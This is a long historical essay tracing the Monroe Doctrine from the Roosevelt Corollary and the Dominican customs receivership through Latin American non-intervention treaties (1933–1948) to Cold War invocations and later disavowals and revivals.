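Even with the new premise, the conclusion is too strong. The United States could have supported Drago's proposal, offered to arbitrate between debtors and creditors, or tolerated blockades that took no territory, as it had in 1902. The prediction about Europe also needed checking in each case. Roosevelt said at Chautauqua that at least one foreign nation had been about to intervene in the Dominican Republic. However, *Letter from Alvey A. Adee to Theodore Roosevelt* (1905) reports that in March 1905 the Italian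 ambassador said he knew of no plan by his government to act at present. This is weak evidence against Roosevelt, since ambassadors do not always know or reveal such plans, and Italy was only one of several creditors.

Roosevelt was unusually open in defending changes to the doctrine's meaning. He said that it had won respect abroad because the United States had not let it "become fossilized" and had adapted "our construction of it" to new needs. He also promised that the United States would never use the doctrine as "a cloak for territorial aggression", but he alone judged whether he was keeping that promise and when a neighbour had misbehaved badly enough to need policing.

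### The Dominican customs houses

Roosevelt first applied the new reading in the Dominican Republic, which had defaulted on its foreign debts. US agents were collecting customs revenue at Dominican ports before he signed any agreement based on the doctrine. *Must Keep Hands Off*, a newspaper report from 1905, explains that they did so under an arbitration award to the San Domingo Improvement Company, a New York firm that had taken over the republic's finances.

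In February 1905 the United States and the Dominican Republic signed a protocol that put US officials in charge of all Dominican customs revenue. The Taranaki Daily News' *San Domingo* (1905) reports that Roosevelt told the Senate he wanted no territory, and that since the United States profited from the Monroe Doctrine, it had to accept responsibilities as well as rights. The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Protest* (1905) describes a statement of 17 February that argued against the protocol with a detailed history of the doctrine.

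The Senate did not approve it. When Roosevelt heard the news in March, he said "It is the abandonment of the Monroe Doctrine", according to the New Zealand Herald. He had announced the police power just over three months earlier and was already treating a refusal to use it as a rejection of Monroe's whole policy.

Roosevelt went ahead anyway and approved a temporary arrangement on 28 March. According to the archive's summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Alvey A. Adee* (Roosevelt, 1905), US citizens would serve as receivers at the ports, and creditors would take no further steps until the Senate had ratified a treaty. The receivers gave 45% of the revenue to the Dominican government and set aside 55% for its creditors.

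By August, Roosevelt was claiming that the government received more from its 45% than it had once received from the whole. If so, total receipts had more than doubled. He credited honest collection and the fact that rebels could no longer pay for revolutions by capturing a customs house. He had a strong incentive to present the results favourably, but both explanations are plausible.

In 1907 the Senate approved a revised treaty, which also barred the Dominican government from increasing its public debt without US consent. This clause became important later. Roosevelt had said that the arrangement would remove any need for a protectorate, but the order he had praised broke down after assassins killed the Dominican president, Ramón Cáceres, in 1911. US marines occupied the country from 1916 to 1924.

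### Which interventions rested on the doctrine?

US forces entered Caribbean and Central American countries about a dozen times in the two decades after 1904. The US government usually gave reasons other than the Roosevelt Corollary for these interventions.

| Country and dates | Main official reasons | Connection with the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic, customs control from 1905 | Preventing European intervention over debts | Roosevelt cited it directly |
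| Cuba, 1906–1909 | The Platt Amendment, US terms in Cuba's constitution that allowed intervention | Slight, since the amendment was enough by itself |
| Nicaragua, 1912–1925 and 1926–1933 | Protecting US citizens and property, at the Nicaraguan government's request; later also US canal rights | Mostly in the background |
| Haiti, 1915–1934 | Restoring order after a crowd killed the president | Officials also wanted to keep Germany out |
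| Dominican Republic, occupation of 1916–1924 | Dominican breach of the debt clause in the 1907 treaty | Indirect, through that treaty |

American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution: The Dominican Receivership* holds that the corollary was the theoretical basis for the Caribbean protectorates "whether expressly mentioned or not". This is probably right about the Dominican occupation. Roosevelt used the doctrine to justify the customs arrangement, which later became a treaty. That treaty was the legal ground for sending in marines, so by 1916 the United States no longer needed to cite the doctrine. The claim is weaker for Cuba, where the United States had already given itself a separate right to intervene.

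Haiti falls somewhere in between. Robert Lansing, the secretary of state in 1915, later said that the United States had wanted both to end anarchy and to stop any foreign power from gaining a foothold there. Monroe had also wanted to keep foreign powers out, but he had not proposed governing other countries to do it, as the United States did in Haiti for nineteen years. In 1920 General George Barnett, who had just stepped down as head of the Marine Corps, reported that US marines and the local force they led had killed 3,250 Haitians during the occupation.

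### The Senate extends the warning to companies

In 1912 US newspapers reported that Japanese investors wanted to buy land at Magdalena Bay, on Mexico's Pacific coast. A fishing port there could have become a naval base. In response, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge proposed a resolution, which the Senate passed 51 to 4 on 2 August.

The Lodge resolution concerns any harbour or other place in the Americas from which a foreign military could threaten US safety or communications. It declares that the United States "could not see without grave concern" the possession of such a place by a company whose ties to a non-American government gave that government practical control. Monroe had addressed his warning to European governments, but the Senate extended it to Asia and to private buyers, and objected to a purchase before anyone had done anything hostile.

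Lodge said that the resolution rested on a nation's right to protect its own safety, which was older than the Monroe Doctrine, but most people have treated the resolution as an extension of the doctrine. It expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind the president or anyone else.

The Senate's earlier resistance to Roosevelt probably had more to do with who made foreign policy than with how far the doctrine reached. In 1905 the New Zealand Herald's correspondent thought that senators were guarding their powers over foreign affairs against the president, and with this vote, seven years later, the Senate widened the doctrine itself.

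### Roosevelt's defenders and Latin American critics

Roosevelt's defenders point out that in 1904 European empires had recently divided up most of Africa, a court had just rewarded three of them for using force, and several Caribbean governments could not pay their debts. The historian Matthias Maass regards the corollary as an update of the Monroe Doctrine for an age of imperialism. On this view, the realistic alternative to US customs officers was German or Italian ones, who might never have left.

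Some economic evidence supports Roosevelt's policy. In 2005, the economists Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier found that government bonds from countries in the US sphere of influence rose in price by an average of 74% after he announced the policy and began to act on it. Investors evidently expected these countries to pay more reliably. But bond prices reflect creditors' prospects, and a government can pay its creditors more reliably while its citizens lose control of how they are taxed and ruled.

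Latin American critics objected to that loss of control. In 1904, before Roosevelt's message, the Nicaraguan poet Rubén Darío addressed a poem to him that called the United States the future invader of Spanish America. Eight years later, US marines were in Nicaragua. The complaint also applied to Olney, who had ignored "the sensitive pride of the Spanish Americans", as Carl Russell Fish wrote in *The Path of Empire*. Olney had claimed to defend the independence of the continent's republics while calling the United States sovereign over the continent.

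The Chilean jurist Alejandro Álvarez was more conciliatory. In *The Monroe Doctrine from the Latin-American Point of View*, he compared the legal thinking of the two Americas, hoping to find common ground. He distinguished the doctrine, which he believed Latin American countries shared, from the United States' policy of dominating its neighbours. This let him oppose the interventions without giving up the doctrine's protection against Europe.

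Other historians see less continuity between Monroe's doctrine and the corollary than Maass does. Serge Ricard considers the corollary an entirely new principle, and Walter LaFeber thought that Roosevelt had reversed the doctrine. Monroe objected to outside control, so these critics have the stronger case about the doctrine's meaning. Roosevelt's defenders are more persuasive about his motive, because his fear of European intervention was reasonable even if he overstated it.

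US officials did not always admit that the doctrine had changed. In 1923 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes's *Observations on the Monroe Doctrine* described the original policy as "live and let live", with no imperialistic designs. This was a fair account of much of the 1823 message, but US marines were occupying both Haiti and the Dominican Republic when he wrote it. Five years later a State Department lawyer, J. Reuben Clark, argued in a memorandum that the doctrine did not justify the corollary.

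### New leaders or new power?

The usual explanation for the change is that the United States became a great power in 1898, when it defeated Spain, took Puerto Rico and the Philippines, and occupied Cuba. Roosevelt linked the doctrine to military strength, warning in his 1904 message that insisting on it without a strong navy would be "a mere boastful sham". By the end of 1907 he could send sixteen battleships on a voyage round the world.

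But Olney made his claim three years before the war with Spain, so the war cannot explain the first step. The country's growing wealth is a better explanation, and Olney gave "infinite resources" as the reason for US supremacy. His appointment as secretary of state mattered too. Cleveland was president both when Bayard held that post and offered friendly neutrality in 1886, and when Olney demanded arbitration in 1895. The country had grown stronger in between, but it is hard to imagine Bayard writing Olney's despatch.

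Roosevelt's own change of mind is more informative. Between 1901 and 1904 he went from tolerating European punishment of a misbehaving republic to wanting the United States to do the policing. His taste for action stayed the same, but the blockade, the Hague ruling and the canal had come in between. This suggests that circumstances explain much of the change, although a different president might have responded to them by backing Drago.

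Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat who became president in 1913, is the strongest evidence against an explanation based on leaders. He criticised his Republican predecessors' use of US financial power in Latin America, and promised that year that the United States would never again seek territory by conquest. He then ordered the occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic, which went further than anything Roosevelt had done in either country. Wilson had different ideals from Roosevelt, but he inherited the same navy, the same canal and the 1907 treaty.

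## The doctrine as a shared rule of non-intervention, 1902–1948

Latin American lawyers were already reading Monroe's message as a rule against intervention before Theodore Roosevelt announced his police power. On 29 December 1902, during the blockade of Venezuela, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, sent his country's minister in Washington a note that he hoped would reach the US secretary of state. Drago wanted the United States to recognise the principle that a public debt could not justify armed intervention or a European power's occupation of American territory (Scarfi, 2025, *The faces of the Monroe doctrine in Latin America*).

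Drago drew on the ideas of Carlos Calvo, an earlier Argentine jurist. The encyclopedia entry *Drago Doctrine* says he went further than Calvo by specifying that economic claims give no legal right to intervene militarily. He also invoked the Monroe Doctrine, although Monroe had not mentioned debts. In 1907 he called it "a formula of independence", which the United States had proclaimed for its own peace and safety and the other republics had then adopted for theirs. So Drago accepted that the United States had written the doctrine, but thought any American republic could now invoke it.

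Drago's immediate target was Europe, but his rule about debts was general enough to cover US forces too. The US government did not endorse it.

### Álvarez's American law

In Scarfi's account, Alejandro Álvarez, the Chilean jurist who separated the doctrine from US domination, treated it as the founding principle of a separate American international law. Álvarez argued that monarchies, the balance of power, interventions and "armed peace" had shaped international law in Europe, whereas the American states were republics that favoured cooperation and the peaceful settlement of disputes. He thought that the American states' shared practice amounted to its own body of law. Under the doctrine as he understood it, neither continent could interfere in the affairs of the other.

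*The Trump Corollary to the Monroe Doctrine*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a lecture by Álvarez. He called the doctrine a rule "professed and accepted by all the states of the New World" and denied that it was the United States' own policy.

That was more a hope than a description. Several Latin American governments had appealed to the doctrine since the 1820s, but others rejected it, and US officials never accepted that anyone else could interpret it. The argument also had a gap, since a rule that keeps two continents apart does not stop one American state from invading another. Álvarez filled that gap in 1923 with a draft code of American international law. It barred every state from intervening in an American state's internal or external affairs against its will, and allowed only friendly and conciliatory action. Scarfi thinks this wording deliberately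 left some room for exceptional cases where fundamental rights were at stake.

Álvarez wrote the draft for the American Institute of International Law, which he had founded in 1912 with James Brown Scott, a US lawyer who had advised the State Department. The institute was based in Washington and funded by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and some Latin American jurists wanted nothing to do with it.

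### The critics and the League of Nations

One of those jurists, Isidro Fabela, was in charge of foreign affairs for the Mexican leader Venustiano Carranza when US forces occupied Veracruz in 1914. He and Carranza rejected the Monroe Doctrine as an arbitrary protectorate with no legal force. The Cuban jurist Emilio Roig de Leuchsenring attacked the occupation of the Dominican Republic and complained that the US government had given the doctrine an "elasticity" that harmed the republics it was supposed to protect. Scarfi's earlier article, *Denaturalizing the Monroe Doctrine* (2020), describes such critics as a distinct legal tradition within Latin American anti-imperialism.

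The Covenant of the League of Nations, its founding treaty, gave them a new reason to object. President Woodrow Wilson had told the Senate in 1917 that all nations should adopt Monroe's doctrine as "the doctrine of the world", so that none would try to extend its rule over another. Two years later he needed to reassure senators that the League would not restrict the United States in its own hemisphere. Article 21 of the Covenant therefore stated that nothing in it affected the validity of "regional understandings like the Monroe doctrine".

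The article did not define the doctrine, and states had not agreed on one, although the word "understandings" suggests that they had. Fabela took the article as proof that most European countries were content to leave the United States dominant in the Americas. Roig compared the doctrine to a contract that looked bilateral but had been dictated by one party, "its sole executor and judge". The Senate then refused to join the League, so the United States gained recognition for the doctrine without accepting any of the League's obligations.

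Codification means turning a voluntary statement into a treaty or law that others can enforce. Article 21 is a poor example because it named the doctrine in a treaty but left the United States to decide what the doctrine meant. Roig's complaint was therefore sound, even though Wilson had described the doctrine as a limit on every nation, including his own.

Before the 1928 Pan-American conference in Havana, Fabela sent the Latin American delegates a list of questions to put to the United States. He wanted them to ask how it defined the doctrine and its scope, whether the doctrine suited Latin Americans or bound them, and whether US interventions were compatible with Pan-American cooperation. The United States had still not answered these questions clearly more than a century after Monroe's message.

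Latin American lawyers pushed for a stricter rule than Álvarez's, first at a meeting of jurists in Rio de Janeiro and then in Havana the following year. Scarfi names Luis Anderson of Costa Rica and Carlos Saavedra Lamas of Argentina, who both favoured an absolute ban on intervention. The US delegation to Havana, led by Charles Evans Hughes, resisted, and the conference ended without adopting a rule.

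### What the Clark Memorandum says

The US State Department produced its own narrower reading later that year. In August 1928 Frank Kellogg, secretary of state under President Calvin Coolidge, had signed a pact in which governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. He expected senators to ask how the Monroe Doctrine fitted with the pact, so he asked his undersecretary, J. Reuben Clark, to study the doctrine.

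jreubenclark.co's *Clark Memorandum*, a page by admirers of Clark, describes how the study came about. Anna O'Neil, a former assistant solicitor, had researched the doctrine's history, and the paper grew to more than 200 pages. Clark noticed that it did not refute the Roosevelt Corollary, and put a refutation into his 17-page summary, which he dated 17 December 1928.

According to the same page, Clark "repudiated" the corollary. The encyclopedia entry *Clark Memorandum* states that he did not repudiate intervention. The memorandum's text shows that both are correct.

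*Memorandum on the Monroe Doctrine* (Clark, 1928) reduced the doctrine to five points, all of which concern European powers or their colonies. Clark concluded that the doctrine did not apply to "purely inter-American relations". If a European power violated it, the United States would act against that power, not its Latin American victim, unless the two had conspired. Under the corollary, the United States instead policed the Latin American country to keep Europe out. Clark therefore found that the terms of the doctrine did not justify the corollary, "however much it may be justified" by self-preservation.

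Clark held that every country had a right of self-preservation, with or without the doctrine. He used this right to explain US arrangements with Cuba, Santo Domingo (the Dominican Republic), Haiti and Nicaragua. He wrote that these arrangements fell outside Monroe's doctrine but expressed a national policy that also arose from "the necessities of security or self-preservation". He did not call any of them wrongful or propose ending them. In his view, the United States could wipe out the Monroe Doctrine and "lose nothing of its broad, international right".

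The memorandum rejected the corollary as an interpretation of the Monroe Doctrine but left the United States with a separate justification for the same interventions. If the government had adopted the memorandum, the doctrine's official meaning would have changed, but the United States would not have had to withdraw any marines.

Clark's argument could have supported a stricter conclusion, because at one point he described self-preservation as covering acts that "challenged our existence". Dominican debts and disorder in Haiti fell far short of that, so applying this test would have ruled out most of the interventions. Clark did not apply it to those cases. The phrase "security or self-preservation" is much looser, and would let a government defend almost any intervention near its borders.

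Clark disagreed just as clearly with Álvarez about who controlled the doctrine. He called it "purely unilateral" and insisted that the United States alone decided when someone had violated it and what to do about it. In his reading, the doctrine made the United States a guarantor of Latin American independence, but "without the obligations of a guarantor". Drago and Álvarez had wanted a rule that Latin American states could invoke themselves, but Clark's reading gave those states no such right.

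Clark also thought that separating the doctrine from the interventions would relieve it of many criticisms. He ended by calling the doctrine a "wholly effective guaranty" of Latin American freedom against Europe. That claim is hard to reconcile with Spain's annexation of the Dominican Republic in 1861 or Maximilian's reign in Mexico.

In February 1929 Kellogg asked Clark to redraft the main points so that US diplomats could deliver them to Latin American governments. Herbert Hoover, who became president the next month, had doubts, and the diplomats never delivered the points. When the State Department published the memorandum in March 1930, the government called it "merely the private opinion of a former undersecretary". Journalists who had been waiting for an official redefinition treated it as one anyway. The historian Gene Sessions challenged that view in *The Clark Memorandum Myth* (1977)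 and judged that the memorandum had little influence on policy.

### Montevideo, 1933

Hoover withdrew the last marines from Nicaragua in January 1933. Two months later his successor, Franklin Roosevelt, committed the United States to "the policy of the good neighbor" in his inaugural address. The phrase soon became the name of his policy towards Latin America. The Good Neighbor policy was friendlier than the Roosevelt Corollary, but it was also a unilateral declaration that a later president could drop.

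Latin American governments wanted something firmer. In October 1933 Saavedra Lamas, by then Argentina's foreign minister, secured a South American anti-war pact. It required its members to respond to a war by peaceful means and without intervention, "either diplomatic or armed". He presented the pact as already agreed at the next Pan-American conference, in Montevideo that December. Scarfi credits this with moving the debate away from Álvarez's moderate draft and towards an absolute ban on intervention.

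Saavedra Lamas asked the delegates, "What is intervention, if not violence?" Herminio Portell Vilá of Cuba said that the United States had coerced his country into accepting the Platt Amendment. José Manuel Puig Casauranc of Mexico said that the Monroe Doctrine "annoys us, disunites us, hurts us", and that even a favour humiliates its recipient unless it comes from a reciprocal obligation. He was objecting to unilateral protection itself, so a more generous interpretation of the doctrine would not have satisfied him.

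The Seventh International Conference of American States' *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1933) gave the critics much of what they wanted. Article 8 denies every state "the right to intervene in the internal or external affairs of another". Article 11 prohibits military occupation of another state's territory "even temporarily", which would have ruled out a brief occupation of a customs house. Under Article 4, a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them, which contradicts Olney's argument from US strength.

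Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state, led a delegation that included Clark. The delegation voted for the convention but attached a long reservation. Hull said that no government need fear US intervention "under the Roosevelt Administration". He regretted that the conference had no time to define the convention's terms, and promised that until they were defined, the United States would follow the policies it had pursued since Roosevelt took office and "the law of nations as generally recognized and accepted".

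Each part of this weakened the commitment. The assurance covered one administration, while the convention was meant to last indefinitely. The undefined terms left room to argue about what counted as intervention. Many lawyers at the time also thought general international law allowed a country to use force to protect its citizens abroad, one of the reasons the United States had given for landing troops in Nicaragua. The Senate approved the convention in June 1934 with a reservation.

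The convention also left earlier treaty obligations in force, so it did not end the US right to intervene in Cuba. The United States and Cuba ended that right by treaty in 1934, and the marines left Haiti the same year.

The 1933 Montevideo conference adopted the convention on states' rights and duties. The Organization of American States (OAS) came later, with its 1948 charter, although some summaries date it to 1933.

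### Closing the gaps, 1936–1948

In January 1936, Franklin Roosevelt proposed a special conference on keeping the peace in the Americas, according to a chronology on the online archive ibiblio. The conference met in Buenos Aires that December and adopted a protocol on non-intervention, which *Beschlüsse der Konferenz von Buenos Aires zur Sicherung des Friedens* (1937) reproduces.

The protocol declares intervention by any party in another's affairs "inadmissible", whether "directly or indirectly, and for whatever reason". The last phrase matters most because Clark had kept intervention available by justifying it as self-preservation instead of under the Monroe Doctrine, and the protocol bans it on either ground. Unresolved disputes over the protocol's meaning go to conciliation, arbitration or a court. In 1928 Clark could write that "we alone determine" how to apply the doctrine, but by 1936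 the United States had agreed not to be the only judge of the non-intervention rule.

This time the US delegation attached no reservation, and the US government archive govinfo lists the protocol as proclaimed on 16 September 1937. Enforcement was still weak, because a violation led only to consultation among the parties, and any party could leave with a year's notice.

In a separate convention at Buenos Aires, the American republics agreed to consult one another if a war elsewhere threatened their peace. Monroe had reserved the judgement of whether such a threat existed to the United States. The *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*, usually called the Rio Treaty, went much further in September 1947. It treats an armed attack by any state on an American state as an attack on all of them, and obliges each member to help meet it. Adams had refused Colombia a similar alliance in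 1824.

Article 1 of the Rio Treaty forbids members to threaten or use force in ways that break the treaty or the United Nations Charter, but the treaty has no separate clause on non-intervention. Its main contribution was a collective procedure for deciding on action. Two thirds of the members can order measures such as breaking diplomatic relations or cutting off trade. These measures bind every member, except that none has to use armed force without its consent. Article 6 also lets members act on any situation that might endanger the peace of the Americas, which is a very broad condition.

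In 1948 the American states adopted the charter of the Organization of American States. Article 15 extended the ban on intervention to any "group of States" and applied it to threats and other interference as well as armed force. Article 16 banned economic or political coercion intended to force another state's will and gain advantages from that state. The United States therefore could not lawfully replace marines with a trade embargo to extract concessions.

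The charter's ban on intervention has an exception in Article 19 for measures to maintain peace and security under existing treaties. The Rio Treaty could not have worked without it, since members could hardly resist an aggressor without intervening against it. But the exception also gave a government that wanted to intervene a reason to describe its target as a threat to the peace of the continent and to seek votes for measures against it.

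| Text | Operative wording on intervention | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Montevideo Convention, 1933 | No "right to intervene in the internal or external affairs of another" | A treaty rule, with a US reservation |
| Buenos Aires protocol, 1936 | "Inadmissible", "directly or indirectly, and for whatever reason" | No exception for motive; outside settlement of disputes about meaning |
| Rio Treaty, 1947 | No separate clause; limits on the threat or use of force | Mutual defence and collective decisions |
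| OAS Charter, 1948 | No intervention by a state or "group of States", "for any reason whatever" | Bans on threats and economic coercion; an exception for collective security |

Scarfi argues that the Monroe Doctrine lost its original meaning at Montevideo and became a principle of American international law. Álvarez's work did help put non-intervention on the agenda, but Scarfi also observes that the convention dropped every reference to the doctrine, which seems more important. The four texts created a separate rule that limited what the United States could lawfully do in the doctrine's name. None of them defines the doctrine, repeals it or transfers it to joint ownership, so Monroe's message remained a US declaration that a later president could quote. During the Cold War, several US governments broke the treaty rule.

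### Why the United States accepted the rule

According to Sessions, the policy of dominating the region by force had failed by 1930 because the interventions seldom achieved their vague goals and faced public opposition at home and abroad. The occupation of Nicaragua was probably the worst case, since the marines who returned there spent years fighting a rebellion.

The threat Theodore Roosevelt had seen in European creditors had also shrunk. Germany had lost the First World War, and Britain and France owed the United States large sums. The United States could now give up the corollary without much of the risk that had originally justified it.

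The policy was already in trouble before the Depression. Kellogg ordered Clark's study in 1928, a year before the stock market crash, and the arguments in Havana were earlier still. The Depression may have hastened the withdrawals by making distant occupations harder to afford and foreign customers more valuable, but it probably mattered less than people sometimes suppose.

New presidents do not explain the start of the change either. Coolidge was president both when the marines returned to Nicaragua and when Clark wrote his memorandum. Hoover, a Republican, began the withdrawals that Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, completed. Roosevelt had been a senior official in Wilson's Navy Department during the occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic, yet by 1928 he was arguing publicly that the United States should stop intervening alone. His change of mind suggests that experience mattered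 more than party or character. Roosevelt still made a difference in 1936, when he called the conference that produced the stricter protocol, whereas Hoover had been unwilling even to send out Clark's much milder reading.

Other historians give more credit to Latin America. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes a campaign to end US interventions by creating international norms against them. "Soft balancing" means opposing a stronger state without using military force. *Article Review 71* (Darnton, 2017) identifies Argentina, Colombia and Mexico as the main states in that account. McPherson (2020) asks why Latin American diplomats persuaded the United States to accept resolutions against intervention at Pan-American conferences but made no progress at the League. He attributes this only in small part to outside conditions and more to long activism that succeeded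 in the late 1920s and early 1930s.

This explanation accounts for the form of the result better than its timing. Latin American jurists had been making the case since 1902, through the years when the United States intervened most, so their pressure was not enough while Washington still thought that occupations worked. The United States could have withdrawn its troops, published a milder interpretation of the doctrine, as Kellogg had planned, and kept the right to change its mind. It signed treaties because Latin American governments kept asking for a rule that it could not revise alone. By 1936 it also wanted their help in case of another European war, which gave them something to bargain with.

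## Cold War use, disavowal and revival, 1950–2026

The treaties of 1933 to 1948 banned intervention but let the American states act together against threats to the peace. In April 1950 Edward Miller, the US assistant secretary of state for Latin America, sought to reconcile the two. He defended the interventions of the early twentieth century as protective and argued that the American states would have to deal with any similar dangers jointly. The ban stayed in force, but its effect during the Cold War depended heavily on whether a communist government counted as a danger from outside the hemisphere or as a country's own affair.

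### Guatemala, 1954

In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala began giving peasants uncultivated land, including some owned by a US firm, the United Fruit Company. Guatemalan communists supported the reform, and President Dwight Eisenhower's administration concluded that the country was falling under Soviet influence.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles first turned to the inter-American system. In March 1954 he persuaded a conference in Caracas to adopt a declaration that communist control of an American state would extend to the hemisphere "the political system of an extracontinental power". The wording differed only slightly from Monroe's warning about political systems, but the declaration did not name him. Only Guatemala voted against it, while Mexico and Argentina abstained. The declaration called for foreign ministers to meet and consider action under existing treaties, but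 it did not authorise force.

In June a small rebel force that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained invaded from Honduras. Guatemala appealed to the United Nations Security Council, where the US ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., told the Soviet Union to "stay out of this hemisphere" and insisted that the Organization of American States (OAS) should handle the complaint. Lodge was the grandson of the senator behind the 1912 resolution on Magdalena Bay. Árbenz resigned on 27 June, before the OAS foreign ministers could meet. Three days later Dulles told Americans that communism in Guatemala had been "a direct challenge to our Monroe Doctrine".

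So US officials used the OAS before the coup and the Monroe Doctrine after it, but neither had authorised what the CIA did. Secretly overthrowing an elected government plainly breached the OAS Charter. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Gaddis Smith's *The Last Years of the Monroe Doctrine, 1945-1993*, the historian contends that Eisenhower used the doctrine as a cover for the overthrow. That seems right about the public explanation, since the administration used the doctrine to tell Americans why they should welcome Árbenz's fall while denying its own part in it.

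The doctrine's meaning also changed. No Soviet forces had entered Guatemala, and Dulles based his case on the loyalties of Guatemalan communists, so a country's domestic politics could now count as a foreign intrusion.

### Cuba, 1962

Cuba fitted Monroe's warning better, because a European power was sending weapons there. Fidel Castro took power in 1959 and allied the country with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in 1960 that the Monroe Doctrine was dead and ought to be buried. In 1961 the United States again broke the non-intervention rule by organising a failed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs.

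By late summer 1962, politicians of both parties wanted President John F. Kennedy to invoke the Monroe Doctrine. Time's 1962 article *The Durable Doctrine* called it the "rock" on which the United States might base action against Cuba. Senator Thomas Dodd wanted Kennedy to use it to proclaim an embargo on communist military shipments. Time also quoted former president Harry Truman, who blamed the trouble on Eisenhower, saying he "didn't have the guts to enforce the Monroe Doctrine".

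On 29 August a reporter asked Kennedy what the doctrine meant to him. Kennedy replied that it "means what it has meant" since Monroe and Adams, namely that the United States would oppose a foreign power extending its power to the western hemisphere (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He gave this as the reason for cutting off trade with Cuba and working through the OAS to isolate it.

Kennedy's summary left out half of the 1823 message, Monroe's promise to stay out of Europe's internal concerns. By 1962 the United States had troops in West Germany and nuclear missiles in Italy and Turkey. No president had formally withdrawn the promise, but it had fallen out of use over two world wars. When Kennedy described the remaining half as the whole doctrine, no one at the news conference objected.

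Government lawyers were more cautious than the politicians. The Justice Department's opinion *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962), dated the next day, concluded that the United States could use force to remove Soviet missile bases from Cuba, but that it would first have to turn to the collective security organisations it belonged to, if there was time, and use the least force necessary.

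The preamble to the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 87-733* (1962), a resolution of 3 October, quotes Monroe's warning about political systems, the Rio Treaty's promise of mutual defence and a declaration by the OAS foreign ministers. The resolution declares that the United States is determined to stop Cuba from spreading its system by force, and to prevent an "externally supported military capability" there that endangered the United States.

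Later that month US spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. In the address, which the European history archive CVCE reproduces, he said that the missiles defied the Rio Treaty, the UN Charter, the resolution of Congress and "the traditions of this Nation and hemisphere". That last phrase was the closest he came to mentioning the Monroe Doctrine. *Kennedy Speech Cuban Missile Crisis* records that he also asked for an immediate OAS meeting under articles 6 and 8 of the Rio Treaty.

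The OAS met the next day and recommended that its members take all measures, including armed force, to keep further Soviet weapons out of Cuba. No government voted against it. Kennedy signed his proclamation, *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba* (1962), that evening. It cites the OAS recommendation and the congressional resolution, again without naming Monroe. The blockade began on 24 October.

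Kennedy probably left Monroe out because he needed the votes of Latin American governments, many of which disliked the name. The treaties therefore changed how he acted as well as what he said. They did not settle whether the blockade was legal. The UN Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional bodies, and the Soviet veto made that impossible. US lawyers replied that the measures were not enforcement action because the OAS had only recommended them. That distinction is rather weak, since warships were stopping another country's cargo.

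### The Dominican Republic and the Johnson Doctrine

In April 1965 part of the Dominican army rebelled, and some of the rebels wanted to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom officers had overthrown in 1963. President Lyndon Johnson sent in marines on 28 April. In his first televised statement (1965), Johnson presented the landing as a rescue of Americans and other foreigners, and said the OAS Council would be "kept fully informed". Kennedy had asked the OAS for a vote before he began his blockade, but Johnson informed it only after the landing had begun.

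By 2 May Johnson had a second reason for the landing. His *Report on the Situation in the Dominican Republic* (1965) claimed that communists, many of them trained in Cuba, had taken over a popular democratic revolution. Johnson said there had been no time to consult anyone before the landing. He said revolution was normally "a matter for that country to deal with", but called for action by the hemisphere when its object was "the establishment of a communistic dictatorship". Commentators named this the Johnson Doctrine.

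Johnson's test depended on the aims of a revolution, whereas Monroe's had depended on the conduct of a foreign power. Even the Caracas declaration referred to an international movement. Johnson said that the conspirators took orders from abroad, but his rule would apply even if they did not. It also left him to decide what a divided group of rebels was trying to do. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, concluded later that year that officials had exaggerated the communist danger, and that fear of a communist government, more than concern for American lives, had driven the decision to intervene.

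Johnson referred to the OAS repeatedly in the speech but never mentioned Monroe. He cited a 1962 declaration by the American states that communism was incompatible with the inter-American system. But condemning communism did not authorize the United States to land troops, and the OAS Charter prohibited even temporary military occupation. In the same speech, Johnson said that no nation "can or should take it upon itself" to interfere in Dominican affairs, yet he ordered 6,500 more troops to the country.

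On 6 May the OAS voted fourteen to five to create a joint force. A Brazilian general commanded it, and most of its troops came from the United States. The vote made the occupation formally collective, which was roughly the arrangement Miller had described in 1950, except that the United States had first acted alone.

The International Court of Justice applied the non-intervention rule more strictly than US presidents did. In 1986 it held that the United States had broken the rule by arming rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing government and mining the country's harbours. The court relied on customary law because a US reservation kept it from applying the OAS Charter directly. President Ronald Reagan's administration had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The treaties and the court had made it fairly clear what counted as intervention,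 but they had not given anyone the means to stop the United States from intervening.

### Kerry's disavowal

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 removed the main Cold War reason for citing Monroe. On 18 November 2013 John Kerry, President Barack Obama's secretary of state, told an OAS audience that "the era of the Monroe Doctrine is over". According to the transcript in the Washington Free Beacon's *Kerry*, he said Monroe had declared that the United States would "unilaterally" act as the region's protector. MercoPress' *Kerry declares the Monroe Doctrine dead* (2013) reports that the audience applauded. Kerry said the new relationship would rest on decisions the countries made as partners, not on US declarations about when to intervene.

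Kerry needed to repair relations with Latin America. Earlier that year he had called the hemisphere "our backyard", and President Evo Morales of Bolivia had expelled the US aid agency after the remark.

Few people in Washington thought he was giving up much. According to an article in the Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine, the doctrine was a relic and "no serious person" expected the US to intervene militarily to defend a sphere of influence in Latin America. Twelve years later, US forces seized the president of Venezuela.

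Kerry's statement, like Monroe's, was weak because it was only a speech. He attached no treaty or statute to it, so a later administration could abandon it without repealing anything. In February 2018 another secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, called the doctrine "as relevant today as it was the day it was written". In April 2019 President Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said it was "alive and well".

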